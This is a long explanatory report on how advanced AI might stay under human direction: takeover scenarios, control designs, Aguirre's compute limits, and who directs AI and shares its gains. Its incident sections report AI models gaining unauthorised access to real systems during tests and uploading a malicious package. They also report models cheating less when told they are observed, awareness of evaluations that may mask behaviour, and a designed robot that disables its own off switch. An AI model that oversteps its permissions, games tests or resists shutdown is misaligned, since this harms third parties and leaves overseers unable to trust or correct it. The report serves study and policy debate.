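# Advanced AI under human direction: who would control it and who would share the gains

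## What human-directed AI scenarios are and how they differ from takeover

In human-directed AI scenarios, AI becomes far more capable than it was in the early 2020s but still acts on people's instructions or for their purposes, whoever those people are. These scenarios differ from the more familiar ones in which machines seize power or abundance settles people's old disputes. In human-directed scenarios, people still disagree over who decides what the AI does and who gets what it produces.

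In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. The argument for expecting one usually relies on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Designing AI is one of those tasks, so a machine that outperforms people at it can build a better machine, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues trace this idea of an "intelligence explosion" to the British mathematician I. J. Good in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Once the machines are far ahead, what happens depends on their goals, and nothing in the process guarantees that those goals include human welfare. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) suggests that a conquering AI might regard people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and that its reasons could be as hard for humans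 to understand as the ivory trade would have been for elephants 100,000 years ago.

In human-directed scenarios, AI may become just as capable as in AI takeover scenarios, but its makers keep it obedient. The danger then comes from the people giving the orders. Tegmark, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, points out that whoever first develops superhuman AI gains enormous power over everyone's future without a single vote. In a human takeover, one person or a small group uses obedient AI to gain lasting, illegitimate control. This may happen through an AI-enabled coup, in which AI does the work that a usurper once needed soldiers and officials to do.

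The principal is the person or body whose instructions an AI follows: a user, a company's board, a government or conceivably a world assembly. An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its principal wants, which takes more than obeying the letter of an order. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and the wish was granted so literally that he turned his daughter to gold when he hugged her. An AI has value alignment if it acts on good values of its own, even against its principal's orders. If the principal wants to rig an election, an AI with perfect intent alignment helps, while an AI with value alignment refuses. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its legitimate overseers correct it, retrain it or shut it down. An AI with excellent values could still lack corrigibility if it trusted its own judgement over theirs.

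### Who directs and who gains

In remarks to the *Guardian* that MIT News reprints, Tegmark describes the optimistic scenario as developing superintelligence in a way that "allows us to control it and benefit from it". The people who control it need not be the people who benefit. A dozen engineers could control a machine that benefits the whole world, or an electorate could vote on what AI may do while nearly all the profit goes to shareholders. In 2019 Cullen O'Keefe, then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave a talk on the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large future profits. He said his project dealt with the benefits of AI and left control aside, although he thought there was a reasonable case for humanity to control advanced AI collectively.

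Together, the two questions give four kinds of outcome, and Tegmark's book has an example of each. The examples in the top row are versions of what he calls the "enslaved god", a superintelligence confined by humans. Those in the bottom row come from his account of *Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain in which robots take over almost all work.

| | Few people gain | Nearly everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
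| **One ruler or small group directs** | One ruler who keeps everything: the controllers of the only superintelligence live like gods and use other people as servants and entertainment | One ruler who shares: the same controllers use it to end disease, poverty and crime everywhere |
| **Many people direct** | Many directors with unequal gains: private owners run the machines, and most Americans, now unemployable, live in drab welfare housing | Many directors with shared gains: robots build whatever people ask for, and everyone draws an income from the government |

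In the top right cell, everyone lives comfortably because the ruler wants them to, but they are insecure because nobody has the means to object if the ruler or the ruler's heir stops wanting this. Tegmark warns that the noble goals of an AI's controllers may turn into horrible ones over a few generations.

Spreading control does not by itself guarantee that the gains are shared, as the bottom left cell shows. *Manna*'s America has no tyrant, property rights hold, and owners direct their own machines. Yet the jobless majority live out of sight of the rich, with contraceptives in the water to reduce their numbers. "Many" can also mean anything from a few thousand shareholders to an entire electorate, and where a society falls in that range probably matters as much as its row in the grid.

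*Liberalism Forever* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, argues for staying in the bottom row with the institutions that liberal countries already have. It draws an analogy with Marx, who saw industrial capitalism pushing down wages and concentrating power, and predicted a crisis that only a post-capitalist order could resolve. Instead, wages rose, inequality fell below its level in Marx's day, and political power spread. The essay credits the liberal institutions of the early industrial nations, such as property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government. This is a fair warning against assuming that a bad trend will continue. But those institutions operated in economies where owners needed workers. O'Keefe notes that AI could erode the need for human labour and so close the path to development that industrialisation opened, which would make the nineteenth century a weaker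 guide than the essay's slogan suggests.

### From Good's docile machine to the common good principle

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the idea of an AI takeover to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

The human-directed alternative appeared within the decade. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurred. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a better-known 1965 article, he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep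 it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this article at length in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*.

Writers who quote the sentence often drop that condition, as a Gizmodo article complains. They also tend to omit the paper's opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. With both included, the passage reads as a gamble, because humanity needs the machine but can live with it only if it stays obedient. The condition is odd because Good expected the machine to tell us how to control it, so it would have to be somewhat docile before those controls existed. He also didn't specify who "us" refers to.

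In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that enforces itself, if enough people adopt it and can monitor one another.

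A singleton is therefore different from the top row of the grid. A democratic world republic would be a singleton with billions of directors. Five rival dictators, each with their own AI, would be several powers with five directors in total.

Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems that several independent powers might never solve, such as arms races and a wasteful scramble for space. If people set it up in advance, it could also keep one state or clique from using a technological lead to appropriate enormous resources. The argument against a singleton is that everything depends on one power. When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

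If several powers each command a superintelligence, Tegmark expects the arrangement to be short-lived, because the side that believes its AI is stronger has a motive to strike first, and the weaker side has a motive to cut corners on keeping its AI confined. These arguments rest on incentives, and there is no historical case of superintelligence to test them against. Bostrom considered it only "more likely true than not" that a singleton will eventually form.

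In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added a rule about gains, the common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought it best to agree on this early, while nobody knows who will come out ahead, but recognised that few people think the matter important at that stage. The principle requires widely shared gains (the right-hand column of the grid) but doesn't specify who should be in control (the rows), so even a monarch could follow it.

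### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

*Life 3.0* contains the best-known list of possible AI aftermaths, with twelve scenarios. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, summarises each in a sentence or two. Half of them fall outside this report's subject. In "conquerors", "descendants" and "zookeeper", AIs exterminate people, succeed them or keep a few as zoo animals. In "1984", "reversion" and "self-destruction", nobody builds superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society returns to an Amish-like way of life, or humanity kills itself off by other means. The other six differ widely in how power and comfort are distributed.

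| Outcome | Power in human hands | Material benefit | Human-directed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | Total for whoever controls the AI; other people have what the controllers allow | Anything from worldwide plenty to servitude | Yes |
| Egalitarian utopia | People govern themselves, and no superintelligence exists | Nearly free goods and an income that covers any reasonable need | Yes, with less capable AI |
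| Gatekeeper | People decide everything except whether to build another superintelligence | Helpful robots, a permanent ceiling on technology, no promise about shares | In part |
| Protector god | People feel in control while a hidden AI steers events | Discreet help, some avoidable suffering, technology far below what the AI has | No |
| Benevolent dictator | None over the basic rules; people choose which themed sector to live in | Luxury and leisure for all, without poverty or disease | No |
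| Libertarian utopia | Rights over one's own property, for as long as the AIs respect them | Comfort for many and squalor for some, with AIs richer than anyone | No |

The entries in the last column depend on whether people can still change what the AI does. The benevolent dictator pursues human flourishing, an aim its makers chose, but residents who want a different society don't say so because challenging the AI would be suicidal. In the libertarian utopia, humans and superintelligent AIs live side by side under property law. Many landowners sell a little land to the AIs for a permanent basic income. The AIs need nothing else from them, and Tegmark sees no good reason for the AIs to keep respecting human property rights.

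The gatekeeper is the hardest to classify. People give it a single purpose, which is to stop any rival superintelligence with the least possible interference, but they cannot later change that purpose or stop the gatekeeper itself, so it is only partly human-directed. It might go as far as erasing researchers' memories of their progress. It leaves every other decision to humans, and would not intervene even if they caused great suffering or went extinct.

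In these six scenarios, people's comfort and their say in how society runs do not always go together. The benevolent dictator provides the most lavish life but almost no say, while the gatekeeper leaves people nearly all the say but guarantees them no comfort. The enslaved god offers both, but only its controllers are certain to get them. Tegmark thinks that some AI researchers aim for this scenario by default. It has drawbacks even when it works. Cautious controllers would use only inventions they could understand and build themselves, so their technology would lag behind what a free superintelligence could deploy. They would also need a form of government that lasts for millennia, neither too centralised nor too fragmented, and open enough to learn but closed enough to keep the AI from reshaping its values. Tegmark's example of the most durable organisation so far is the Catholic Church,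 which has lasted two thousand years and which critics fault both for changing too little and for changing too much. If the AI is conscious, there is also the question of whether it is ethical to keep it enslaved.

The egalitarian utopia avoids that question only by assuming that its robots feel nothing. It also assumes that technology stops short of superintelligence, and Tegmark notes that *Manna* never explains why. The novel's citizens share a network of brain implants that keeps improving and might become superintelligent. The network can also watch through people's senses and disable their limbs if they seem about to commit a crime, so even in this scenario much depends on who runs it.

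### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

Tegmark chose his outcomes to span the range of possibilities but acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive. The more recent *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios for policymakers, developed through a stated procedure: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published them on 10 July 2025. Each scenario has two endings, and the scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control development.

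To build its scenarios, a team at the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change high-stakes decisions. It kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, whether one developer leads by a year, and whether a binding international safety agreement exists. Treating each as a yes-or-no variable gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with comments from 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry. In the first draft of Arms Race, rivalry between the United States and China ended in acute conflict, but the experts persuaded the team to add an ending with a long standoff.

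A procedure like this can expose combinations that one person writing a scenario would miss, and it lets a government check one policy against several futures. It cannot show how likely any of those futures is. The team decided against assigning probabilities, and it did not filter by likelihood either. It left out the combination of powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and no large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. That omission removes one of the more hopeful ways for many people to direct strong AI.

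None of the nine variables concerns who receives the gains, which is half of the grid, and the team excluded job loss because they saw it as a consequence of other factors. The scenarios do address distribution. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the Big AI scenario ends either with tireless digital workers who drive growth and leave human labour behind, or with a handful of firms so dominant that governments cannot challenge them. In the gentler ending of Plateau, everybody has cheap, modest AI by 2029.

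The team stopped taking in new material in April 2025, and later events have not matched the Plateau scenario, in which AI agents still lose track of long tasks and progress has levelled off by late 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has found that the length of the software tasks they can complete is growing rapidly. In March 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. By late 2026 AI agents often finish software work that would take such a person a day or more. Superintelligence does not yet exist, but AI writes most of the code at the few leading laboratories, which already direct stronger models than any they have released.

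## Choosing how capable the AI is and how it is tied to human purposes

Before people decide who will instruct a very capable AI, its designers have to decide how much it will do without instructions. If the AI only answers questions, people make every decision about what happens next, but they have very little to decide if it has a long-range goal and is free to choose how to pursue it. Designers can also limit what the AI can do, so that a mistake in these choices does less harm.

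### Tools, oracles, genies and sovereigns

Of the four types of system that Bostrom describes in *Superintelligence*, the tool leaves the most to people. It is software, such as a route planner, that does a job without pursuing goals of its own. The user chooses the job, looks at the result and decides whether to act on it. A tool can still be unsafe, because a powerful program that searches for solutions can find ones that nobody had in mind. Bostrom gives the example of a search program that researchers used to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Its winning design was a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers in the laboratory. That was harmless, but a much stronger search for, say, a way to end a disease could return a plan with side effects that the user doesn't notice.

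An oracle is an AI that answers questions, while people choose the questions, judge the answers and act on them. Judging the answers is difficult because the most valuable ones are those people could not have worked out themselves, and an oracle with its own goals could slant its answers to influence the people who rely on it. Bostrom points out that even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs. Advice on how to run an economy is hard to check. Even an honest oracle helps whoever is asking, including someone who asks how to seize power.

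A genie is an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one. People still choose each goal and can stop giving commands if they dislike the results, but the genie chooses the means, and some results cannot be undone. A genie that takes its orders literally can give people what they asked for but not what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Bostrom suggests that a genie could describe the likely outcome and ask for confirmation before acting, which helps only as far as people understand the description. The AI agents of 2026 are closest to genies because a user sets a task and the agent may work on it for hours before reporting back.

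A sovereign is an AI that pursues broad, long-range goals without waiting for orders. People choose its goals once, when they build it. If they choose badly, or their descendants come to want something else, there may be no way to change those goals. Tegmark's benevolent dictator is an example. One advantage of a sovereign is that it has no operator whom a usurper could bribe, threaten or replace.

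The boundaries between these types are easy to cross. An operator could ask an oracle to design a genie, or order a genie to behave as a sovereign. The type restricts the AI only as long as the people in charge want it to, so someone has to prevent them and their competitors from switching to a more autonomous type.

### Aguirre's ban on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to outlaw artificial general intelligence (AGI) and encourage tool AI instead. He describes AI systems by their autonomy (how independently they act), generality (how wide a range of tasks they cover) and intelligence (how well they perform those tasks). He reserves the term AGI for a system that matches or exceeds top human ability in all three. Such a system could replace a person, and he thinks the most acute risks come from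 this combination. Tool AI is AI whose makers limit its autonomy, generality or capability so that people stay in charge of what it does.

| Properties of the AI | Aguirre's examples | Treatment he proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Only one of the three | A bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, the Go program AlphaGo | The least problematic, and the easiest to exempt from special liability |
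| Autonomous and general, but weak | A trustworthy personal assistant with limited abilities | Ordinary liability, which depends on fault |
| Autonomous, but narrow | A self-driving car | The considerable regulation that cars already face |
| General and intelligent, but passive | An oracle | Ordinary liability, with major efforts to manage it |
| All three at a high level | AGI and superintelligence | Prohibition, backed by limits on compute and the strictest liability |

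Lawmakers would struggle to define intelligence precisely enough for a ban, so Aguirre also proposes limits on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. He would cap the total compute behind any model's output, including training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed at which a model runs at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A system running at full speed would use up the total in about 116 days. When he published the essay in March 2025, nobody had trained a system with 10²⁷ FLOP. Developers would have to report their use once it reached a hundredth of either limit, which for speed meant roughly a thousand of the AI chips then in common use. A handful of companies make and supply such chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the limits without watching ordinary computer users.

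Better algorithms would weaken a fixed limit on computation. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, a government would have to cut its limit tenfold about every two and a half years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. He accepts that computation might eventually become irrelevant, and that regulators would then need rules based on capability or risk.

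Liability could start sooner than regulation, since the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force. Under Aguirre's plan, the developers of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, whether or not they were at fault, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. A developer could escape this strict liability by showing that its system was small, weak, narrow or passive, or that it had strong enough guarantees of safety and control. He hopes companies would then choose not to build AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

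Aguirre calls an AI system "strictly controllable" if people are closely involved in what it does, don't delegate key decisions to it, and have guarantees from its makers that limit what it can do when it acts alone. Each guarantee must include a probability of failure and "a reason to believe that number". Engineers already publish such figures for other safety-critical machines. For AI, he looks to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as that a human can shut it down. In 2025 this worked for short programs and simple properties. He hopes that AI itself will help to prove more, and that engineers will build large systems out of parts that people can monitor, none of them close to AGI.

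The plan's weakest point may be its distinction between passive and autonomous systems. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, and that people may find it easy to turn a very general and capable system into an autonomous one. An oracle that qualified as a tool when it was released could therefore become forbidden AI if a customer made it autonomous. When Aguirre wrote, autonomy still lagged behind the other two properties, but by late 2026 leading models combine broad ability with long stretches of independent work. A government that adopted his plan now might have to withdraw products that people already use, and he warns that reversing a deployment is exceedingly difficult.

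The plan also delays some benefits. Aguirre argues that the delay would be smaller than people expect, because narrow systems can be superhuman with little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much compute as the language model GPT-4. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer. In his view, humanity can wait until AGI is safe and "almost everyone" will still enjoy the rewards, whereas a rushed mistake could be irreversible. People who die in the meantime would miss those rewards, so the argument persuades only if the risk of an irreversible mistake is large enough to justify their loss. He leaves open whether humanity will one day choose to build more sovereign systems. *AI 2040: Plan A* similarly places a pause in capabilities before a handover to AI.

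### Relying on slow diffusion and ordinary institutions

People may be able to stay in charge without any such ban. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the slow reorganisation of work needed to benefit from them. Each stage has its own delays. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines. Where errors can kill, as in medicine, regulators and cautious customers add to the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

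That would leave time to adapt the methods that societies already use for other hazardous technologies, including audits, fail-safes, regulation and liability. More and more of people's work would be specifying and supervising what AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone would give a machine power, since humans have always extended their abilities with tools and would do the same with AI. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few licensed developers because they think this would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning that societies prepare to absorb harms they cannot prevent. They disagree with Aguirre, who wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful systems for anyone to modify.

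High test scores in 2026 don't refute the thesis, which allows capabilities to advance well before their effects appear. Progress at paid work is harder to reconcile with it. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often reviewers judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Most projects still failed, and clients still have to decide to hire an AI, but a sixteenfold rise in about a year leaves institutions much less time to adapt than they had with electric motors.

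Some of the usual delays also disappear when a developer is its own first customer. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research without waiting for a hospital to budget for it or a regulator to approve it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The rest of the economy could remain slow to adopt AI while development gets faster.

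Other results from the same model family fit the older picture better. Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on scenarios in biology and rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Yet no report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found the model poor at judging how new its ideas were or which technical details mattered most. An organisation that relied on the model would still need people who could make those judgements.

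Slow diffusion probably still protects a hospital or a court from sudden change. It gives less protection inside the laboratories, and almost none against a model that causes harm during testing, as several did in 2026, before any customer has adopted it.

### Rewarding an AI for increasing human power

Another approach lets the AI act on its own and builds human control into its goal. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that considers a wide range of goals people might have and tries to keep as many as possible within their reach, without trying to learn which ones they actually have. Human goals change and are hard to infer, so an AI that acts on a guess about them can do damage when the guess is wrong.

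The proposal builds the AI's objective in five steps, from one person's chance of reaching one goal to the choice of an action.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A person's effective options | X = Σ p(g)^ζ, summed over possible goals g | p(g) is the chance that the person would reach g if they pursued it |
| The person's power | W = log₂ X | Measured in bits: two certain options give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits |
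| The AI's reward at one moment | U = −(Σ X^−ξ)^η, summed over people | Always negative, and closer to zero when people have more power |
| Long-term value | V = expected value of U₀ + γU₁ + γ²U₂ + … | Adds up present and future rewards, with later ones counting slightly less |
| Chance of choosing action a | Proportional to (−Q(a))^−β | Q(a) is the discounted long-term value the AI expects after a |

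The estimate of p(g) allows for human error, habits, social norms, and what other people and the AI will do. In their experiment, Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, which rewards reliability. Two certain options then count as 2, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results, counts as only 1. The last row makes the maximising "soft", meaning that the AI usually takes the action with the best expected result but sometimes takes another. This should limit the damage if the formula omits something important about power.

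The penalty on unequal power comes from the third row. With ξ set to 1, each person adds 1/X to the total that the AI tries to keep small. If two people have eight certain options each, the total is 1/8 + 1/8, or 0.25. If one has twelve and the other four, they have the same number of options between them, but the total rises to 0.33. If one person has a single option left, that person adds 1, and no gain for the other can make up for it. Heitzig and Potham present this as protection for a person's last real choice. The exponent η, slightly above 1, similarly discourages trading people's power now for more power later.

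This protection weakens as the population grows. Suppose three people have two options each, for a total of 1.5. If the AI takes one person's choice away and gives the other two eight options each, the total falls to 1.25, which the AI counts as an improvement because lower totals are better. A follow-up paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), proves more generally that a person's last choice is safe against gains to k other people, each starting with one bit, if k is no larger than 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33. The designer's choice of ξ therefore determines how far a majority may gain at one person's expense.

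The 2025 experiment used a gridworld, a small simulated room made of square cells. A human wanted to reach a green cell but could not open the locked door in the way. The robot didn't know which cell the human wanted and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside so the human could pass. Nobody had programmed those steps or rewarded them directly. The robot learned them because each one helped put more cells within the human's reach. The room held only one human, so the experiment did not test the penalty on inequality. The 2026 paper derives a revised formula from explicit axioms and leaves larger experiments to a companion paper.

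Heitzig and Potham list several side effects. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. If it did research for people, it might gain more power than they did, because only the robot would understand some of the findings. It would also tend to protect its own existence, because the more it helps people, the more power they lose when it is switched off. In the 2026 analysis of a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, the robot disables the destroy button under most assumptions. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or its help makes too much difference to them.

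An AI like this is not fully corrigible, because its legitimate overseers could not always shut it down. Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether the side effects are undesirable, because by their measure each one increases human power overall. But people who think the measure is wrong need that destroy button, and the formula gives their disagreement no special weight. They could set goals for themselves every day while losing control over the rule that governs the machine, which makes this AI closer to a sovereign than to a genie. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach, including the AI's picture of the world. If that picture were convenient but inaccurate, the AI could believe it was empowering people when it was not.

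### Obeying a bad principal or overruling a good one

All these designs have to settle what the AI does when its orders conflict with good values. Suppose a government orders its AI to enforce a quarantine on a whole city. An AI with perfect intent alignment obeys, which saves lives if the disease is real but helps to end a democracy if the quarantine is a pretext for detaining the opposition. An AI with value alignment refuses to enforce a quarantine that is a pretext, but it may also refuse to enforce a real one if it misjudges the disease or gives liberty more weight than voters do.

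Intent alignment allows mistakes to be corrected, because a principal who sees a bad result can give a different order. It also requires less of the designers, who have to make the AI understand its principal but do not first have to settle what is good. But it provides no moral check on the principal, whereas human soldiers and officials might refuse a usurper's orders.

An AI with value alignment could supply that check, but it would depend on people in a different way. Somebody has to choose its values and train it to hold them, so direction would come from the company or government that trained the AI rather than the person giving it orders today. If the trainers chose badly or trained the AI imperfectly, a lack of corrigibility would make the mistake hard to undo. An outsider would also find it hard to tell a principled refusal from a malfunction.

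In simulations described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, some AI agents helped users commit fraud, while others covertly changed code and so stopped serving the people they worked for, whatever their reasons. Both failures can occur in the same generation of models, so a developer can't assume that making a model less obedient will make it better behaved.

Developers could compromise between full obedience and independent judgment. They could build an AI that obeys its principal only within the law, or one that refuses to take part in something harmful but still lets its overseers correct it or shut it down. The second kind would refuse to help a government detain the opposition but would not fight the government to prevent the detentions. How obedient an AI should be depends partly on whether misaligned AI or misuse by its principals is the larger danger. All of these arrangements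 assume that developers can reliably make an AI behave as they specify.

### How well models kept to their instructions in 2026

They can't yet do this reliably. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without the safeguards of released versions. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, 15 real systems ran the package within about an hour, and Anthropic believes that most belonged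 to security companies that routinely scan new software. Anthropic judged that the model had "behaved recklessly" despite considerable evidence that its surroundings were real. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases.

To look for more cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models at work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no chance to reach a real system, so four in 481 million understates how often models fail when they do have the chance.

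The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, so the model had the chance to act outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth, and affected real people and organisations. This rate does not indicate how often the model oversteps in ordinary use, because the model was asked to break into a simulated network with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic also reports that monitoring of use inside the company found a later model, Mythos 5.1, exceeding its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

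AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

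Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as the two faults behind the incidents. Neither involves a model overruling its principal for moral reasons or working towards a secret goal, and the oversteps by Mythos 5.1 were also aimed at finishing the user's task. These failures resemble those of a genie that carries out a command at the expense of its principal's wider wishes. A more capable genie with the same fault could do much more damage, even without wanting power for itself.

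Newer models score much better. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported results from a sandbox (an isolated test environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees.

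But some of the improvement may come from models recognising that they are being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, though considering this need not change what a model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites a more telling figure from Anthropic's audit of the finished model. In 43% of transcripts, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

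One small experiment suggests that a model behaves better when told it is being observed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with tighter safeguards, a task that it often cheated on. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Anthropic and AISI had already disagreed in October about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

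By Aguirre's standard, there is not sufficient reason to believe the 3.1% figure. It measures how the model behaved in a test, but the people who rely on the model need to know how it behaves when it treats the consequences as real. More generally, AISI says developers cannot yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended.

Developers and testers did pause work after incidents. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed frontier training without live internet access. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after the Mythos 5 incident and was ready to resume most of its evaluations by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).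 Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite both pauses as examples of ordinary institutions working. But OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days, and the company itself decided when to begin and end it.

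## Choosing who gives the AI its instructions

A president, a legislature or a group of allied governments might have ended OpenAI's pause earlier or later than the company did. The main candidates for principal, the party that gives the AI its instructions, are a single leader, a company, a national government, a coalition of states, and everyone, with each person directing their own AI.

| Principal | Who could remove it | Who has no say | What speaks for it |
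|---|---|---|---|
| One leader | Nobody, unless soldiers, officials or rivals keep some power that doesn't depend on the AI | Everyone else | Quick decisions, and one person to hold responsible |
| A company | Its board and shareholders, or a state that regulates it or takes it over | The public at home and abroad | Technical skill, and rivals who can offer something better |
| A national government | Voters, legislators and courts, if the country is a democracy | Foreigners | Elections, laws and courts that already exist |
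| A coalition of states | Its members, by outvoting the leading state or walking out | People in other states | Members can restrain one another and have less reason to race |
| Everyone, each with an AI | Nobody could remove them all, but police and courts could act against individuals | People who cannot get or afford good AI | No single person or office for a usurper to capture |

The right to remove whoever gives an AI its instructions means little if they can use the AI to prevent their removal. A company's board can dismiss a chief executive today because the staff, the banks and the police will act on the board's decision. If AI did most of the staff's work and obeyed the chief executive, the board might be unable to enforce a dismissal.

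More than one party usually directs an AI. A company trains a model and limits its use, a customer gives it instructions within those limits, and a government may order the company to change those limits. It therefore matters whose instructions the AI follows when they conflict.

Giving everyone an equal right to use AI could still leave some people with far more of it than others. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Someone who can afford to run ten thousand copies of a model can do things that someone with one copy cannot. Wide access would also give AI to malicious users. Narayanan and Kapoor propose preparing society to absorb the harm these users do, an approach that is more convincing for fraud than for an engineered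 pandemic.

### The danger in successful alignment

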